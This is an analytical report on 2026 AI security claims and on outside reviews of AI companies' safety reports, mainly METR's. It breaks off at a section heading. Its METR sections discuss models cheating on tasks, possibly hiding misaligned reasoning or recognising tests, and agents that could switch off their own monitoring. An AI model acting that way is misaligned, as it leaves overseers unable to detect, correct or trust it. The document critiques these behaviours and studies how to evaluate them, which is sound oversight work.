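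In May Anthropic started a public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. A company could use such a ledger to mislead people by committing to a hundred guesses and later revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a code, even when it withdraws the finding. The dates are less reliable. Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard, the web page that carries the ledger, that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the code. To prove when a commitment became public, a reader needs a dated copy of the page saved by someone outside Anthropic.

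### The 198 reviewed reports

The main statistical support for the April claim came from 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had reviewed by hand. In 89% of them, or about 176, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as Claude had. In 98%, the two ratings were within one level of each other. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical-severity flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

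Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of flaws relied on just 198 reviews. But 198 is a respectable sample if it is random. With 89% agreement in the sample, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/198), or about 2.2 percentage points. The true rate of agreement would probably lie within two standard errors of 89%, between 85% and 93%.

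The bigger problem is that the formula assumes every finding was equally likely to be in the sample. Anthropic first sent its reviewers the flaws that seemed most severe, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain how the 198 were chosen for review.

Suppose a model reports 10,000 findings, of which 2,000 are clear-cut and 8,000 are doubtful. Reviewers agree with the model on 89% of the clear-cut findings and 50% of the doubtful ones, or about 58% overall. A company that reviews only 198 clear-cut findings will get an agreement rate of around 89%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Reviewing ten times as many clear-cut findings would shrink the margin to 1.4 points, but the rate would still be about 31 points too high for the whole collection.

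Later results were much less favourable than the April figure. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its outside firms had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If reviewers had still agreed exactly with Claude 89% of the time, as in April, they would have confirmed at least 89%. Excluding false alarms raises the share to only 69%. The comparison is rough, because the April sample may have included flaws that Claude had rated medium or low, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

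The update still used the new rate to project that the model would prove to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of them by then. The projection again assumed that the flaws awaiting review resembled those already reviewed.

### The count from May to November

The totals look very different depending on which stage of the process they describe:

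| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Judged real, of those reviewed | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587 of 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 91.4% | 2,298 in the ledger | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 | 5,087 | 629 |

Even the word "disclosed" could mislead readers. In May the dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had "disclosed." Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, explained on a mailing list that this meant Anthropic had reported them to maintainers, not made them public. Anthropic had sent about 70% of them to maintainers without an outside check. By November the share was 63%, and the dashboard carried a warning that the unchecked reports might include false positives.

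The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, in which Garrity (2026) reviewed the public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck. Garrity found 245 withdrawn findings, more than the 202 marked as fixed, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. VulnCheck sells competing vulnerability information, so it gains from showing that Anthropic's records are unreliable, but other people could check the same ledger.

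That comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of withdrawals doesn't directly measure false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because it duplicated a known problem, or because an edit to the text produced a new code.

But Anthropic's rate of "true positives" is also generous, because it includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. VulnCheck cited a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that another security firm had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report. Such cases show that the model can find real flaws, but those reports did not make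 the software safer.

Garrity also noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger listed only 202, and that separate lists of advisories on the same site disagreed. Anthropic hides the identifiers of flaws until their disclosure window closes, which may explain some of these differences but doesn't obviously explain why one list had 70 catalogue entries and another had 82. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own, so the October figures had overstated how many separate flaws it had reported.

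Severity ratings fell further once maintainers assessed the findings. Among findings with both a rating from Claude and a published rating from maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, though they may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. These percentages may not hold for the other findings.

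Garrity also reports that Mythos flagged five vulnerabilities in the file-transfer program curl. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports about one program are too few to establish an error rate, but they show how much work a maintainer may have to do to find a real vulnerability.

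### Why so few flaws had patches

The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said that businesses using its Claude Security product to fix their own code had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

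The November figures make the first explanation less convincing. Anthropic had sent its first 1,596 reports by 22 May, so the 90 days had long passed for all of them. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. Duplicates and unannounced fixes may account for some of these.

A shortage of maintainers fits the evidence better. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports but patched only 629 flaws. A volunteer can acknowledge a report in a minute and then need weeks to write and test a fix. But the figures would look the same if maintainers had read the reports and decided that many of the flaws were not worth fixing soon. The published totals do not show how often each happened. Anthropic considers patches a slower but more reliable sign of impact than its count of true positives.

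### Outside tests of the model

Whether Mythos Preview was unusually capable is a separate question from whether it had found thousands of serious flaws. The best early evidence on its abilities came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which depended on Anthropic for access but designed its own tests and published the results.

In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete such exercises before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and tested models on a 32-step attack against it, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22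 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the machinery.

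Mythos Preview had less of an advantage on easier exercises. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* estimated from the institute's charts that the model succeeded about 85% and 95% of the time on the two easiest levels, similar to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A company that only needed to test simple attacks might have seen little difference between the models.

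These results are evidence that the announcement was more than marketing. They don't settle Schneier's further claim that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, because the institute mainly tested attacks on prepared systems. Mozilla's results are more relevant to that claim. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. It may have put more effort into the second search, so the model may not account for the whole increase, but Mozilla was fixing flaws in its own product and had little reason to invent them.

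The evidence in April was therefore enough to show that defenders should take the model seriously, but it did not establish how many severe flaws there were. For that count, Anthropic relied on its own model's ratings and a sample that it had not described properly. By November, outside firms had confirmed more than 6,000 flaws of all severities in open-source software. This makes the claim of thousands of real flaws much stronger, but it does not show that Claude had judged their severity correctly.

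### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 outsiders had even less information to check. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes making and breaking codes, cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies, including the internet company Cloudflare, supported the call. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" important but could not share all the details, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

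Government agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply that week.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI to calm these fears. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods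 or the exact dates of their discoveries.

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for this kind of flaw because nobody can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics the way a maintainer can correct a programming mistake in OpenBSD. Every bank, government and website that uses the affected method has to replace it, which can take years, and a 90-day deadline would expose those that had not finished. The companies therefore had a stronger case for secrecy than Anthropic had in April. But they did not name the affected methods, set a date for publishing the details or provide hash commitments, so outsiders may find it hard to establish later what each company knew and when.

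The discovery has some confirmation from outside the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and "valid". The NSA had briefed the centre. Whitehouse's statement is better evidence that the discovery is valid than a hash commitment could be, but the public can't tell whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on their American colleagues.

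Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had been much more open about a different discovery, publishing papers that described a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers soon concluded that the attack was not practical. Their conclusion doesn't apply to the secret weaknesses, which the companies said were unrelated to that work.

Government officials may also have tried to limit the research itself. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted the next day that none of the three had publicly confirmed or denied this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported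 that the administration had requested a pause, partly because some officials feared that China might steal the work, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement mentions no pause, and on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess it and prepare. But she thought it wrong to assume that such discoveries would stay within one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stopped looking, others could still find the same weaknesses, and defenders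 would have less warning. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement to defend continuing the research. Goldwasser also said that modern cryptography is strong because of open inquiry and independent peer review. Most of the cryptographers who could independently review the companies' findings have not seen them.

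## Outside reviews of company safety reports, 2025 to May 2026

In 2025 a critic who followed the companies' safety work reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests for dangerous abilities and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. Over the following year a few outsiders examined such claims more closely, sometimes with evidence the public never saw.

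### Unexplained thresholds and low scores

The critic first complained that the companies rarely explained why a score meant a model was safe. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model, which scored near the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that o3 could not already do so. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

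Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion. It also stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous. The critic accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores looked reassuringly low, though the company had not said what score would worry it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found the same gap when they compared the three companies' system cards.

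The second complaint was weak elicitation. The critic gave three cases in which someone got a much higher score by testing the same model differently or by recalculating the result. They are history now, since newer models have long replaced the ones involved:

| Test | Company's score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51 | The nonprofit METR had already drawn more out of the same model |
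| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The company later allowed the model several attempts |

In the first case, Anthropic gave its newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a score of 0.24, less than half what METR had got from the older model.

Extra attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The higher figure is relevant if a user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a programmer often can by running the code. It is misleading if nobody can tell the good answer from the bad ones.

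The critic admitted to picking bad examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. Better elicitation also did not always change the verdict. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be correct, although the company's test could not support that conclusion.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

On 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models:

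| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Keeping a password in the hidden instructions secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
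| Answering factual questions without inventing things | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Avoiding deception and other scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall |

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

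The exercise gave mixed results on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resist jailbreaks. VentureBeat oversimplified them when it reported that both companies had found that these models do. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off. Anthropic also listed o4-mini, a reasoning model, among the models more willing to help with misuse.

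OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had probed particular OpenAI models until they found conversations that made the models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude scored well, but it might have done worse against attacks designed for it.

A competitor's test is still informative. The competitor knows how such models go wrong, has a commercial reason to look hard for failures, and brings tests that the developer did not use while building the model. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's unusual scenarios, including some on whistleblowing, as a useful check on whether its own models behaved well outside the areas it normally studied. Each company also published results favorable to the other, which is some evidence that neither slanted its findings.

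But the exercise was not independent scrutiny, because each company had a financial stake in how the other looked and needed the other's cooperation. A company that published a damaging report could expect one in return, or no second round. Both also benefit if the public believes the industry can check itself. They chose their own tests and ran them on models already on sale, so the results could not delay a release. In its report, OpenAI pointed out several times that GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise, had improved on the weaknesses Anthropic found.

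### OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model

METR, which does not sell a competing model, runs its own tests and has also begun to review the documents in which companies argue that their models are safe.

One of these reviews concerned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the model, points out that testing such a model as released misses an important danger, because attackers can retrain their own copies to stop them refusing requests or to make them better at causing harm. OpenAI therefore did this kind of retraining itself before the release, for biology and hacking, to see how dangerous the model could become.

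METR (2025) and other outside reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the retraining data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI limited their recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted in its model card, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may be one recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed.

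Several of the changes improved the tests. METR was especially interested in ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a retrained model beat them on that test too, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the model was safe. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and reran every model. It also added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the retraining data to give the retrained model proper practice. METR was fairly generous in its scoring. It had asked for charts showing how biology and hacking results changed with more computing power, and it counted the request as met after receiving them for only one test.

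The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was about thresholds. OpenAI wrote in the model card that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "indicative thresholds" for high capability. When METR asked what the criteria were, OpenAI first said that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It would not tell METR what those thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. The critic's first complaint therefore still applied, even for a reviewer who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

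That agreement also let OpenAI review METR's account before publication. In its discussion of the thresholds, METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, saying that drafts are confidential. METR complied, told readers what kind of passage it had cut, and said that its conclusions had not changed. Because of this meta-transparency, readers know that the draft and the final paper differed on a point METR thought relevant, but they don't know how.

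### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Five days later, Anthropic published a broader document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report considered whether the company's models might, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released an internal review and METR's review alongside the report.

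METR spent about two months on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which lists the material METR saw that the public did not: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and evidence on how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

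METR, unlike readers, could compare the two versions. It reported that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked all of them, and that they covered technical details competitors might have used. METR thought the redactions were justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise some of the hidden evidence about differences between models, and Anthropic added to the public version.

The review changed the report most on written reasoning. OpenAI has warned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR attributed the discrepancy to miscommunication inside Anthropic. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published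 information about the problem in another model's system card.

METR's review also went through several drafts. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR called an issue "significant" if it cast real doubt on one of the report's claims without overturning the main conclusion.

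Two of the remaining significant issues concerned whether Anthropic's tests could detect a model with bad intentions. METR thought Claude Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned reasoning out of its text, or to recognise a test without writing that it had. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be. If poisoning training data took only a few simple steps, a model's failure at long, complicated tasks would be weak evidence that it couldn't do it. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model was not very capable.

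### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

That reason was weaker a few months later, when Anthropic shared its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a considerably stronger model, with METR. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and published its response on 12 March. It also saw a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

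METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the redactions, though METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. The review agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to the argument for that conclusion.

The first was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. Many of the scenarios were artificial, the model could probably tell, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how that affected the results. While measuring the model's abilities, METR itself found 19 attempts at cheating by Opus 4.6, compared with five by the previous model, although it had not checked the two in the same way. METR thought there might be other misbehaviour that nobody had caught, though none of this showed that the model had dangerous goals.

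The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and said that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had initially thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that these five changed their minds only after Anthropic contacted them.

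Readers of the model's public system card could also see this weakness. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi was dismayed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead when its formal tests could no longer rule out the danger. Like METR, though, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision.

Through its access, METR learned of one problem that ordinary readers could not have found. Anthropic told it privately that one of the company's tests of sabotage skills used flawed methods and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think other experiments in the report had unnoticed errors.

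Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. In its second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones and kept both major objections. It now fully agreed that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it remained uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. METR (2026) published the two reviews together and recommended the first, so readers could see the report's original faults as well as what Anthropic had fixed.

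Anthropic had the power to veto the whole publication but did not use it. METR did reword one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR said it hoped to limit such powers to redactions in future. It also had permission to say throughout that a review was under way, which gave Anthropic more reason not to use its veto, since people would have asked what had happened to the review.

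### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

The same survey was even more important in the next document METR reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, dated February, was the first under the company's new policy. One section covered the risk that AI might automate research and development, which could upset the balance of power between countries or speed up the arrival of more dangerous AI. Anthropic rated that risk "very low".

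It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because the model could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. It also argued that the automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

METR began its official review on 6 March. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found weaknesses in every step.

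The most important survey question was how likely it was that Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is hardly a very low risk, Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous result.

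The wording may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. The survey included a statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next danger level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its own experiments on programmers, that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

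Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers suggested a higher risk. Even without pressure, this could bias the result, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and its report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

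An accurate summary would have been that 15 of the 16 people gave the low answer, four of them after a follow-up, and that one did not answer directly. METR (2026) described the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. The error mattered because these answers were the main evidence for the rating, and the person whose answer was missing had at first given a worrying one. METR itself had written in March that all five people who first gave worrying answers had changed them, and learned otherwise only after receiving more detail about the follow-ups.

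The other steps had gaps too. Anthropic offered no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. AI also doesn't have to automate research completely to be dangerous. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed with only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough.

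By May, the months of public use were good evidence, but nobody could have used that evidence to decide whether to release the model, and it did not apply to the model's successors. By the time METR published, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report section nor the review covered.

METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed certain corrections. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. These changes would make the report more accurate but leave its argument as weak as before. The rating did not change. Anthropic again had a veto but redacted nothing this time. In a new report in August 2026, which METR also reviewed, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million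 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Relying on the company's good faith

In its review of the pilot report, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to manipulate the process. For example, it could not directly verify the figures on computing power, which supported the claim that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

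METR tried to make false answers riskier. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object, and it asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its policy. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

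The two most revealing corrections, on the training pressure and the missing survey answer, depended on Anthropic's candour. METR asked the right questions, but if the company had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but a less honest company could easily have kept both problems hidden.

A reviewer who starts from the company's argument may also overlook a danger the company left out. METR therefore wanted outsiders to assess the risks themselves as well. Its May review shows why, because METR needed its own test results to reach a conclusion.

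Anthropic and METR both thought the risk was low at the time of these reviews, so Anthropic had little to gain by misleading METR. A company whose new model had just crossed a danger threshold would have a much stronger reason to slant its answers or choose a more lenient reviewer.

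## METR's investigations inside AI companies in 2026

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it started from an argument Anthropic had written. METR could question the evidence and point out gaps, but Anthropic had chosen the subject and most of the material. In an investigation, the evaluator chooses the questions and gathers evidence itself by testing models, reading internal records and interviewing staff, so it can look into things the company never mentioned.

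Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR's review was limited because it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

METR also carried out its own investigations in 2026. In one, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October.

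### Leaving the Frontier Risk Report unnoticed

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

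The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies could still remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. A passage without a note may therefore still contain redactions, though none that METR considered very important.

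A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, even after reading METR's private report on the company. Nothing published suggests that any company left, but under these terms a departure would have stayed private.

This could mislead the public. Suppose six companies join a study, and the evaluator finds that agents at two of them can switch off their own monitoring. Those two companies read their private reports and leave. The evaluator then publishes an accurate report on the other four, none of which has the problem. Readers see a study in which no company had a serious weakness, when a third of the original participants did, and they don't know that there are two other companies they should be asking about.

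A silent exit can affect a report even if no company uses it, because the evaluator may soften its findings to keep a company from leaving. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its decision to offer silent exits and had made it slower to object to redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the summary thought the admission might be the most important part of the report, because it showed that METR was more dependent on the companies than they were on it.

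The option may also have helped the public learn more, since some companies might have refused to take part without it. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing how many companies started, but there are so few large AI developers that people might guess which one had left.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's next major investigation covered only Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to establish whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If it is, each model may help Anthropic build the next one sooner, leaving less time to check the risks.

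The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free access to the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

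METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, the pace would have increased 1.9 times. METR's main analysis gave that ratio, but other reasonable analyses gave quite different ones:

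| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. Much of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test questions. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

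METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less finely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's scores normally rose 14 points a year but slowed to 10 points a year before that date. A later rise of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the slower pace, but only about 1.4 times the normal one.

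Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this judgement on the index and other evidence. It applied only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Progress on such tasks may not carry over to work where the hard part is deciding what to do. AP (2026) omitted this limit from the summary of its story, where it wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

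According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that the team read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

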